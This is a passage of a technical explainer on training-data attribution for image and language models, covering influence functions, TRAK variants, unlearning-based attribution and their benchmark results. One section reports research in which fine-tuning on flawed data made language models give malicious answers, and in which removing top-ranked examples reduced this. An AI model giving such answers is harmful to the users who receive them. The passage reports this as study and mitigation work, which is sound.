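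| Method | Shapes: combination in training data | Shapes: new combination | Faces: combination in training data | Faces: new combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept-TRAK* | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

For the red triangles, DAS and D-TRAK always listed triangles and never anything red. Both methods score the picture as a whole, and no training image matched all of it. A painting that combines one artist's subject with another's brushwork would pose the same problem.

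The method also did well on a version of Wang and colleagues' exemplar benchmark. In a trial with 48 samples, it ranked the exemplars in the top ten 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for TRAK. Adding the concept loss alone raised TRAK's result only to 26 per cent. Much of the remaining gain came from removing randomness from the noisy pictures and giving equal weight to the gradients at every noise level.

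*Concept-TRAK*'s advantage is largely limited to tracing a concept in one particular picture. To trace a concept in general, the researchers averaged each method's gradients over 256 generated pictures, and the older methods then scored almost as well. On the exemplar benchmark, *Concept-TRAK* averaged 0.91, DAS 0.895 and D-TRAK 0.89. *Concept-TRAK* was better for styles (0.93 against 0.81 and 0.83) and worse for objects.

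These tests all measure retrieval. A training image counted as correct if it showed a triangle, whether or not the model needed that image to learn triangles, so a program that only recognised triangles would have scored perfectly. In the exemplar test, the exemplars trained only the embedding of a new word, not the generator's parameters. The researchers did not test what happens when the top-ranked examples are removed. Other groups have, and they found that a concept can remain without them.

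### Removing the examples that taught a concept

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues used an image classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs. They studied two concepts, snakes and boundaries between fine detail and a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations at one layer and predicts whether the concept is in the picture. They then used TRAK to rank the training images by their influence on the probe's error instead of the ordinary loss.

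Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the network and trained new probes. The new probes detected both concepts as accurately as before. They conclude that the network learns a concept from a broad range of examples rather than a few special ones. The attribution scores also support this conclusion, since they were similar for most of the images that showed the concept.

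The result is striking because the training set contained only about 2,200 photographs of snakes, so removing 10,000 images could have removed all of them. But the new probes were still trained on the original snake photographs, and they may have relied on features such as scales and curves that the network had learned from other pictures. TRAK may also have ranked the wrong images, and Konz and colleagues tried no other method. Their test sets were small, with 170 pictures for snakes and 20 for the boundaries.

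If generators learn broad styles in the same way, a list of the top hundred sources for "watercolour" would be a more or less arbitrary slice of a long ranking with nearly equal scores. An individual artist's style may depend on fewer pictures. Verma and colleagues' imitation thresholds, despite their weaknesses, put the number needed in the low hundreds. Removing an artist's whole portfolio is also a different test from removing only the top-ranked sources.

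Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that removing data can matter during training but make little difference by the end. They studied induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. They replaced the ordinary loss with a measure of how well the head does this, and computed gradients only for the head's own parameters.

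The researchers tested this on four small language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They took the highest-ranked texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, and either left them out or repeated them while the heads were forming. Leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads' development, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had almost no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a retrieval test, because it shows that the ranked texts changed what the model learned and when.

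However, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues had removed the texts or repeated them. The heads even kept developing when the researchers blocked the model from learning from 95 per cent of the texts in one stretch of training. A text can therefore speed up learning that would have happened anyway. Such a text's contribution looks large halfway through training, but would be near zero in a leave-one-out test at the end.

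The influential texts were also unlike what a person looking for sources would pick. Many were computer markup, mathematical typesetting code or repeated meaningless strings. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns in these texts and write programs to generate more of them. Adding the generated texts raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the test period, which suggests that the repetition mattered rather than any particular author's words.

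### When the training set is small

Removal has clearer effects in fine-tuning, where a model trains further on a small and recent dataset. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the ordinary error with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

strength = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the activation for a test input x, and v is the concept's direction, taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on datasets in which half the examples were flawed, for instance because they gave bad medical advice. Such training can also make a model's answers malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the models and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were.

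Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially in every setting, and *Concept Influence* outperformed ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 or 20 per cent could make a model more malicious than training on everything. With a dataset of insecure computer code, the rating rose from about 1 to roughly 10 out of 100.

They also tested a shortcut that needs no gradients and just measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. This is the text equivalent of listing the works with the strongest watercolour feature. The shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the training examples and test questions were about similar things, but sometimes failed completely when they weren't, as with a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics.

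On OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations, the shortcut gave the best result. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that the shortcut ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

So when the training examples closely match a behaviour, resemblance measured inside the model can help show which of them contributed to it. That might hold for a generator fine-tuned on one painter's works. But the experiments involved only language models and small datasets, and they don't show that this method would work for an image generator's original training.

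Another difficulty is that many behaviours have no single known feature. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore fit a formula that predicts a language model's refusals from a weighted sum of 75 sparse-autoencoder features. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they take a single training step and estimate how it would shift the formula's weights, rather than how it would change the ordinary loss.

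One training example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups, and moved a feature for copyright permissions in the opposite direction. A training example can affect features unrelated to its subject, which is another reason not to look for sources by subject alone.

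The formula describes the model poorly. It predicted refusals correctly 64 to 70 per cent of the time. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Habibi and colleagues also had people use the scores to decide which examples to discard. After retraining without those examples, the model handled 84.0 per cent of 200 test prompts correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent when trained on all the examples and 85.0 per cent for the original model. They didn't try removing the same number of examples at random, so the gain over training on all the examples may come from having a smaller or differently balanced dataset.

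### How far to trust the features

Attributing a style through a feature is only as reliable as the feature itself. An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different features. Surkov and colleagues mention preliminary results from language models in which separately trained networks learned largely the same features. But in the later paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that two large autoencoders for the same language model shared about 30 per cent of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type used for SDXL Turbo, were more sensitive to the seed than an older type.

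A set of features needn't be unique to be useful for editing pictures. If adding a direction to the activations turns a photograph-like picture into a watercolour, it does so whatever another autoencoder finds. The lack of uniqueness is a bigger problem for attribution, because two analysts could study the same generator, find different watercolour features and credit different artists. They could reduce this risk by training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur, or by defining the style with labelled examples and training a probe to detect it. However, a probe can detect a concept that the network never uses.

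Features are also often inactive when they should be active. Surkov and colleagues had a language model write a caption for each feature in the block that controls composition, then generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of those pictures, and over more than a tenth of the picture in 40 per cent. With random prompts, it was active somewhere in 6 per cent. They note that some captions may have been wrong and that the generator doesn't always follow its prompt, so the true sensitivity could be higher. They have no such figures for the style block, because the automatic captions for its subtler features were too poor to use, so nobody can yet say how often an inactive style feature means that the style is absent.

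Attribution graphs are incomplete. For features on the image side of FLUX.1, the earlier features in a simplified graph account for 46 per cent of the total on average, and error terms account for another 30 per cent. The method also holds the network's attention fixed, so a graph shows where information came from but not why the network attended there.

Choosing features from an attribution graph can have only a small advantage over simpler methods. FLUX.1 tends to paint stop signs and ladybirds red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, which they chose in several ways. Suppressing companions chosen from the attribution graph produced the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of pictures. Suppressing companions chosen because they were active at the same time as the red feature did so in 76.7 per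 cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Mazur and colleagues reply that the graph's benefit is precision. Its features destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of pictures, against 21.7 per cent for the features active at the same time. The graph also had a wider lead in two other generators, FLUX.1[dev] (81.9 against 62.7 per cent) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (65.7 against 41.4 per cent), although only a vision-language model judged those pictures. In all these tests, the researchers multiplied the features' strengths by −80, far outside their normal range. The tests show that the features can change a picture's colour, but don't measure how much each feature contributed to the original picture.

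## How do influence functions trace an output to training data?

TRAK, D-TRAK and *Concept-TRAK* build on the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depends on a single observation. It compares gradients, and also uses the curvature of the training error to estimate how far the parameters would move without a given training example.

### Following one example's weight to zero

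Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, z_i)

where N is the number of training examples, z_i is the i-th example and ℓ(θ, z_i) is the model's error on it. Every example has a weight of 1/N. Removing an example z takes its weight from 1/N to zero in one jump, but derivatives describe gradual changes. The derivation therefore lowers the weight by a small amount ε and follows the best parameters as they move:

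θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) − ε ℓ(θ, z)

At ε = 0 this is the trained model, and at ε = 1/N it is the model trained without z. The slope at a minimum is zero, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(θ, z), and so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. For a model with one parameter, it is one number measuring how sharply the error curve bends. For d parameters, it has d rows and d columns, and each entry measures how changing one parameter alters the slope along another. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature. When z loses weight, the parameters hardly move in directions where the error surface bends sharply, but they can move far in directions where it is nearly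 flat.

The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at this initial rate until the weight of z reaches zero, which makes the total shift 1/N times the rate. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the error on the query, the output to be explained, gives the predicted change in that error:

influence of z = (1/N) ∇ℓ(θ, query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The raised T means the two lists combine into a single number. If that number is positive, the model would fit the query worse without z, so z helped produce the query.

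For example, we can fit a single number θ to the values 2, 4 and 9 using the error (θ − z)². The best fit is their mean, 5. The second derivative of each error is 2, so H = 2. The gradient of the error on 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, so the predicted shift in θ from removing 9 is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−8) = −1.33. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

The formula falls short because the parameter doesn't move at a constant rate. Its exact path is θ(ε) = (5 − 9ε)/(1 − ε), which has a slope of −4 at the start and −9 by the time the 9 is gone. The formula extends the initial slope over the whole distance. For N values, the two shifts are

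true shift = (mean − z)/(N − 1), predicted shift = (mean − z)/N

The predicted shift is therefore two-thirds of the actual shift for three values and 99 per cent of it for a hundred. With 300 values, made up of a hundred copies each of 2, 4 and 9, removing one 9 shifts the mean by −0.01338, and the formula predicts −0.01333.

The last step, from parameters to query, is also an approximation. Suppose the query is 6. The fitted model's error on it is (5 − 6)² = 1, and the gradient is −2, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will raise the error by −2 × −1.33 = 2.67. Removing it actually moves the parameter to 3, where the error is (3 − 6)² = 9, a rise of 8. The formula correctly predicts a rise, since the 9 did help the model fit 6, but underestimates it by a factor of three. This gap also closes as N grows, because each removal moves the parameters only slightly.

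The gap between the predicted and true shifts remains when a large group is removed. If all hundred 9s are removed, the predictions add up to −1.33, but the true shift is again −2. The error depends on the share of the data removed, which matters when the source is an artist's whole portfolio in a small dataset. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found the same pattern in a small neural network. The error from assuming a constant rate rose sharply as they removed more examples.

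### Approximating the curvature

Nobody can compute the exact formula for a large model. Even the small diffusion model that Zheng and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 35.7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than a thousand trillion entries and take up about five petabytes at four bytes per entry. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

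The crudest remedy, called gradient similarity, is to leave out H and compare the two gradients directly. A training image then scores highly if a training step on it would also lower the error on the query. But without H, the method gives all parameter directions equal weight. If thousands of images push a parameter the same way, losing one of them makes little difference, and gradient similarity doesn't lower their scores to account for this.

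An older technique, LiSSA, keeps the curvature without writing out the Hessian, approximating H⁻¹ times a gradient through repeated small corrections. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that it often needs thousands of corrections, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

**K-FAC**, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, simplifies the Hessian instead. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that part with two small matrices:

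H_layer ≈ A ⊗ Y

The matrix A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and Y does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of A by every entry of Y. The two matrices hold only two million numbers, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of the whole product. But K-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to its gradients. A refinement called EK-FAC remeasures the curvature in each direction.

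**TRAK** shortens the gradients. It multiplies each one by a matrix of random numbers, which in Zheng and colleagues' main tests reduced 35.7 million entries to 32,768. Random projections like this roughly preserve the dot products between long lists of numbers. The score is then

score of z = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × r(z)

where φ is a shortened gradient and Φ is the table of shortened gradients for the whole training set. ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, and with about a billion entries it fits in a computer's memory. The factor r(z) measures how far the model is from getting z right. For a classifier, it is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Researchers can also average the scores over several trained models to reduce the effect of random variation between them.

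### Differentiating through the training run

All these methods look only at the finished model. Unrolled differentiation follows the training run itself. Let r_t be the rate at which the parameters after t steps move as z loses weight. Each training step updates it:

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + (η/B) ∇ℓ(θ_t, z)

Here η is the step size, B is the number of examples in the batch, H_t is the curvature of the error on that batch and I is the identity matrix, which leaves r_t unchanged. Each step carries forward the effect of earlier uses of z, altered by the curvature. The last term adds a new effect only when z is in the batch. This method doesn't require training to end at a minimum, but it requires computing with the curvature at every step. SOURCE, which requires less computation, combines approximate unrolling with the differentiation used in the ordinary influence function. According to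 Zhu and Cangelosi, it is more accurate than ordinary influence functions when many parameter settings fit the data or when training has several stages.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by working backwards from the query through every training step, which gives the influence of all the training examples at once. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of 1 per cent of an image classifier's training images and retraining. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retraining results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned a language model.

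These results show that influence functions can predict retraining almost perfectly in a deep network, and that much of the earlier error came from approximating them. The test kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed in every retraining, which put the older methods at a disadvantage because they predict how retrained models behave on average. MAGIC also requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the gradient only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth, though developers can often modify them to be. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe.

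Another obstacle is that each query needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by combining queries. A single pass can compute any weighted sum of the queries' influences, and a few well-chosen sums are enough to estimate the influences for many queries. They tested this on the same kind of small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Using the method on a finished commercial image generator would still require reconstructing the whole training run.

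### What diffusion models add

A diffusion model has a separate error at every noise level, so an accurate gradient for a single picture has to cover many levels. Zheng and colleagues tested TRAK with different numbers of levels on pictures generated by a model trained on 5,000 small photographs. Its linear datamodeling score (its rank correlation with the results of retraining) was 0.05 with 10 levels, 0.12 with 100 and 0.15 with 1,000. Using 1,000 levels means computing five million gradients for the training set alone.

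Researchers also have to choose which quantity the influence function should explain. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, argue that the natural choice is the probability that the model generates the picture. Since this is hard to compute and differentiate, they consider substitutes, including the ordinary training error, the evidence lower bound and the probability of the sequence of denoising steps that produced the picture.

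Georgiev and colleagues explain one denoising step at a time, with a method now known as Journey-TRAK. From the unfinished picture at a given step, the program estimates the average of the finished pictures that could follow. It adds new noise to this estimate and measures the model's error in removing that noise. The gradient of that error is the query in the TRAK formula. The same training image can push towards the final picture at an early step and away from it at a later one. When Georgiev and colleagues restricted the error to one patch of the picture, the highest-ranked training images were relevant to the object in that patch.

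D-TRAK explains the finished picture, but with a quantity that the model was never trained to reduce. TRAK would normally use the gradient of the training error, and D-TRAK replaces it:

TRAK: gradient of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

D-TRAK: gradient of ‖ε_θ(x_t)‖²

The second quantity omits the real noise, ε, so it measures only the size of the model's prediction, not its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also tried the prediction's average value and other measures of its size, and most of these beat the training error as well. When they mixed the two formulas in different proportions, the mixture that matched the real training error did worst.

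Zheng and colleagues also tested removing the 1,000 highest-ranked images as a group, and D-TRAK's ranking again led to larger changes in the generated pictures than TRAK's. For the model trained on 5,000 photographs, the median CLIP similarity between pictures generated before and after the removal was 0.881 with D-TRAK and 0.943 with TRAK. For a model fine-tuned on 5,000 artworks, the medians were 0.769 and 0.840. The images D-TRAK found therefore mattered more as a group, although the group was a fifth of the training set.

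Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, offer an explanation. Suppose that the real noise at some pixel is 0, the original model predicts 1 and a model retrained without some painting predicts −1. Both have a squared error of 1, so a method that compares errors finds no effect, even though the prediction has moved by 2. Their own method, Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), compares the predictions directly:

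score of z = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_θ′(x_t)‖²

where θ′ stands for the parameters without z, which DAS estimates from gradients and curvature. On this account, D-TRAK does better than TRAK because it leaves out the real noise, but it still loses information by reducing a whole grid of predictions to one number.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by generating 60 pictures twice, before and after removing 1,000 random training images. The change in a picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the model's predictions, but only at 0.257 with the change in its error. This supports their explanation, though even the change in predictions captured only part of the visible change.

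The table shows linear datamodeling scores for generated pictures. The gradient-based methods use 100 noise levels. CIFAR-2 and ArtBench-2 contain 5,000 images each, ArtBench-5 contains 12,500, and CIFAR-10 contains 50,000.

| Method | CIFAR-2 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | ArtBench-2 artworks | ArtBench-5 artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
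| Journey-TRAK | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| TRAK | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D-TRAK | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DAS | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The difference between gradient similarity and TRAK shows that accounting for curvature helps a great deal. Journey-TRAK scores low partly because Georgiev and colleagues designed it for unfinished pictures. The artwork scores come from versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on those artworks, and they measure only the influence of the fine-tuning data, not of the images used in the original training.

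The ranking also depends on what the benchmark measures. This benchmark scores DAS by how well it predicts the change in the model's error, although Lin and colleagues argue that this error is the wrong thing to explain. DAS is also a squared distance, so it is never negative and can't show whether a training image pushed the model towards the picture or away from it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues have a different explanation for part of D-TRAK's advantage. TRAK approximates the Hessian using gradients of the training error, which they think works poorly for diffusion models. They instead derived a version of K-FAC from the model's noise predictions and used it with the ordinary training error. This method scored higher than both TRAK and D-TRAK in all their comparisons. It was also less sensitive to a setting called damping, which helps in practice because tuning damping against the benchmark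 would require retraining the model many times.

So a theoretically motivated method can perform best after all, but some results were odd. The gradient of the ordinary error predicted changes in the evidence lower bound better than the gradient of the bound itself did. Errors at high noise levels sometimes predicted changes at low noise levels better than errors at low noise levels did. For many groups of training images, the method also predicted that removing the group would lower the error on a generated picture, but removal nearly always raised it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions can find important training images but do not predict the size of their effects accurately enough for uses such as copyright disputes.

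### Objections to the theory

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best setting of the parameters, but large networks have no such setting. For example, if two parameters, a + b, are used to fit the mean of 2, 4 and 9, the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and infinitely many others all give 5. Raising a while lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the error, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the curvature can then be negative in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the formula is undefined under these conditions.

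The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. But damping also changes the predicted shift. In the one-parameter example, a λ of 2 doubles the curvature from 2 to 4 and halves the shift from −1.33 to −0.67. Damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, which real retraining doesn't have.

Bae and colleagues worked out what the damped formula does approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the parameters that minimise

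(average change in the model's predictions on the training data) − ε ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s stands for the parameters at the end of training. In other words, it starts from the trained model and makes it fit z less well, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Retraining from scratch can end up somewhere else entirely.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with both the results of retraining from scratch and the proximal Bregman response. They trained five kinds of network on handwritten digits and, for each, removed 20 random training examples one at a time. The estimates' rank correlations with the retraining results were between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting those results. Their correlations with the proximal Bregman response were between 0.52 and 0.99.

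Earlier researchers had taken such failures as evidence that influence functions are "fragile" in deep learning. Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question, and are still useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples. This is a good defence for debugging but a weaker one for crediting artists, because an artist who asks what a model would have produced without their work is asking about retraining. It therefore matters what newer estimates are compared against. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for instance, evaluates its estimates for groups of examples against the proximal Bregman response, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that they predict retraining.

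Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and no attribution method can predict the exact result of a new run. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing every random choice and asking how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Their method gives a definite answer, but only for those random choices, and others might give a different answer.

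In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as a random draw from a range of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that range. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between training runs. In a test with handwritten digits, they looked for training examples whose removal would make the results vary less while hardly changing the average, and retraining confirmed the predicted effects.

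This approach also offers a reply to the objection about the missing minimum. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove that, over a long training run, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function even when there are many minima, apart from a component along the flat directions. The proof assumes that the step sizes shrink suitably, that the run settles in a local minimum and that the removed example's gradient doesn't point along a flat direction. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly affected the predictions. The result helps explain why influence functions work at all in deep networks. But the tests involved only small models, and developers often stop training a large generator well before it settles.

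They also dispute what failed leave-one-out tests show. Since the effect of one example is hard to detect among the random differences between training runs, a low correlation may reflect noise rather than a bad estimate. In their small-scale tests, common attribution methods approximated the range of retrained models well. This argument defends the method against an unfair test, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why one generated picture looks as it does. If an artist's contribution is too small to distinguish from the effect of a different random seed, an accurate estimate of it will be close to zero.

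## What does making a model unlearn reveal about its sources?

Influence functions predict what a model would be like without a training image. Unlearning actually changes the model, using a short round of further training to make it lose what it learned from chosen data. The simplest way to attribute a generated picture with unlearning is to unlearn each training image in turn and check how much worse the model then fits the picture. This would require a hundred thousand rounds of unlearning for a hundred thousand training images.

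In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) made the model unlearn the generated picture instead of a training image, as if the picture had been in the training set. They then checked which training images the model fit worse than before. A single round of unlearning is enough to test every training image.

### Unlearning the output

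The program starts from the trained parameters θ and moves them in the direction that raises the error on the generated picture. Doing only this ruins the model, because it also forgets unrelated things. The researchers therefore add a penalty that stands in for the error on all the training data:

penalty = (N/2) (θ′ − θ)ᵀ F (θ′ − θ)

Here θ′ stands for the new parameters and N for the number of training images. F is the Fisher information, which plays the part of the Hessian in the influence function. It is large for parameters that the training data depend on heavily, so changing those costs more. To save memory, the researchers keep only one number per parameter. Each step is then

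θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, output)

where α sets the step size. Sometimes one step is enough. They also change only the small set of weights that connect the words of the prompt to the picture. The score of a training image z is the rise in its error:

score of z = ℓ(θ′, z) − ℓ(θ, z)

The earlier example of fitting one number to 2, 4 and 9 shows why this works. The best fit is 5, and the query is 6. With α = 1 and the curvature of 2 in place of F, unlearning the 6 moves the fit from 5 to 4.67. The error on 9 rises by 2.78, while the errors on 2 and 4 fall, so 9 gets the highest score.

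The influence function gave 9 almost the same score, 2.67. For a small step, the rise in error is approximately

(α/N) ∇ℓ(θ, z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, output)

which is the influence function with F in place of H. Swapping z and the output doesn't change its value, so the reversal is harmless as long as the step is small. But it also inherits the influence function's weakness: actually removing the 9 raises the error on 6 by 8. The practical gain is that the method measures the change in error on each training image directly, without storing or shortening a gradient for each one.

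Wang and colleagues tested the unlearning method by retraining. They generated 110 pictures with a model trained on the 118,287 images of MSCOCO. For each picture, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked training images and retrained from scratch, training 330 models per attribution method. Removing the top 4,000 images raised the error on the generated picture by 9.8 thousandths with the unlearning method, 9.6 with D-TRAK and 7.1 with TRAK. The error rose by 3.5 thousandths when they removed random images, whether they removed 500 or 4,000, so about that much of each rise comes from retraining alone.

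Unlearning did only slightly better than D-TRAK, and D-TRAK's removals changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. Without the protection against wider forgetting, unlearning did no better than random removal.

On the exemplar benchmark, which uses fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, unlearning performed as well as the best embeddings on objects and clearly better on artists' styles. The researchers can also make the model unlearn just one region of a picture. In a generated street scene, this traced a stop sign and a motorcycle to different training images.

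### Distilling the slow method into an embedding

Scoring one generated picture against MSCOCO takes 2.28 hours, because the program has to measure the error on every training image. Generating the picture takes only 21.5 seconds, and commercial services typically charge 5 to 10 cents for one. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) therefore run the slow scoring method many times in advance and train an embedding to reproduce its rankings.

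They generated 5,000 pictures and found the 10,000 nearest training images for each, using DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. They ranked these neighbours with an improved version of unlearning that uses the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature. Then they trained a small network on top of DINO's image embedding and CLIP's caption embedding, so that the cosine similarity of two items predicts the rank:

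predicted rank = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × cosine + b)))

Here a and b are learned numbers, and ranks run from near 0 for the most influential image to 1 for the least. A tenth of the training examples were random images from outside the 10,000, and the network was trained to rank these random images last. Once the network is trained, attribution is an ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

The table shows the retraining results for the same 110 pictures. Increases in error are in thousandths, and a lower CLIP similarity means the regenerated picture differs more from the original.

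| Method | Time per picture | Error rise, 500 removed | Error rise, 4,000 removed | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO and caption embedding, untrained | 18.6 ms | 4.9 | 8.0 | 0.63 |
| The same, trained on unlearning ranks | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.61 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning, 2024 version | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |
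| Unlearning, improved version | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.58 |

Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of 2,500 to 400,000 times. The lower figure matches the comparison with D-TRAK, and the higher one matches the comparison with unlearning. But the untrained embedding is just as fast, so the speed comes from the similarity search rather than the training. Training improves accuracy, closing roughly half the gap in error rise between the untrained embedding and the improved unlearning method. The reported times also exclude computing 50 million ranks beforehand.

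The method also runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 400 million training images, but the evidence there is much weaker. Retraining was too expensive, so the researchers tested only whether the embedding reproduced the slow method's ranking of each picture's 100,000 nearest neighbours. Training improved the match, but the test ignored any influential image outside those neighbours, and any mistakes in the slow method carry over to the embedding. The method also needed caption embeddings for Stable Diffusion, because image embeddings alone did much worse. The slow method's scores seem to follow the captions, which is a concern for visual artists because a caption may not describe how a picture is painted.

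### Regenerating from the same noise

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, remove more of the training data. They generate 20 pictures and list the top-ranked 2 per cent of the training set for each. They then remove everything on the 20 lists, up to 40 per cent of the data, retrain from scratch and regenerate the pictures from the same noise. As a control, they do the same with random lists.

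The test relies on seed consistency, which means that the new model turns the same noise into nearly the same picture if the removed images didn't matter. Serrà and colleagues found "strikingly high similarity" even after removing 40 per cent of the data at random. They summarise the results of six runs as the chance that a picture changed more after the chosen removals than after random ones. A score of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removals, and 1 means it always did better.

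The 2024 unlearning method, which had performed best on MSCOCO, scored only 0.51 to 0.55 here, perhaps because its lists hardly depended on the picture. The lists for two different pictures shared 26 to 40 per cent of their images, compared with 2 per cent for random lists. Serrà and colleagues suspect that the method's formulation and its hard-to-tune settings caused the low scores. They also used a different kind of diffusion model, so a good result on one generator may not carry over to another.

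Their own method, MUCS, continues ordinary training while it unlearns the output. It lowers

average error on training data − 0.2 × error on output

and stops when the output's error is close to that of an untrained network. It then scores each training image by its relative change in error:

score of z = average of (ℓ(θ′, z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / (ℓ(θ′, z) + ℓ(θ, z))

Both models receive the same noise. Using different noise lowered the result by 19 per cent, more than any other change the researchers tried. MUCS scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on ArtBench-10's artworks and 0.76 on MSCOCO. But it takes 23 to 57 minutes per picture.

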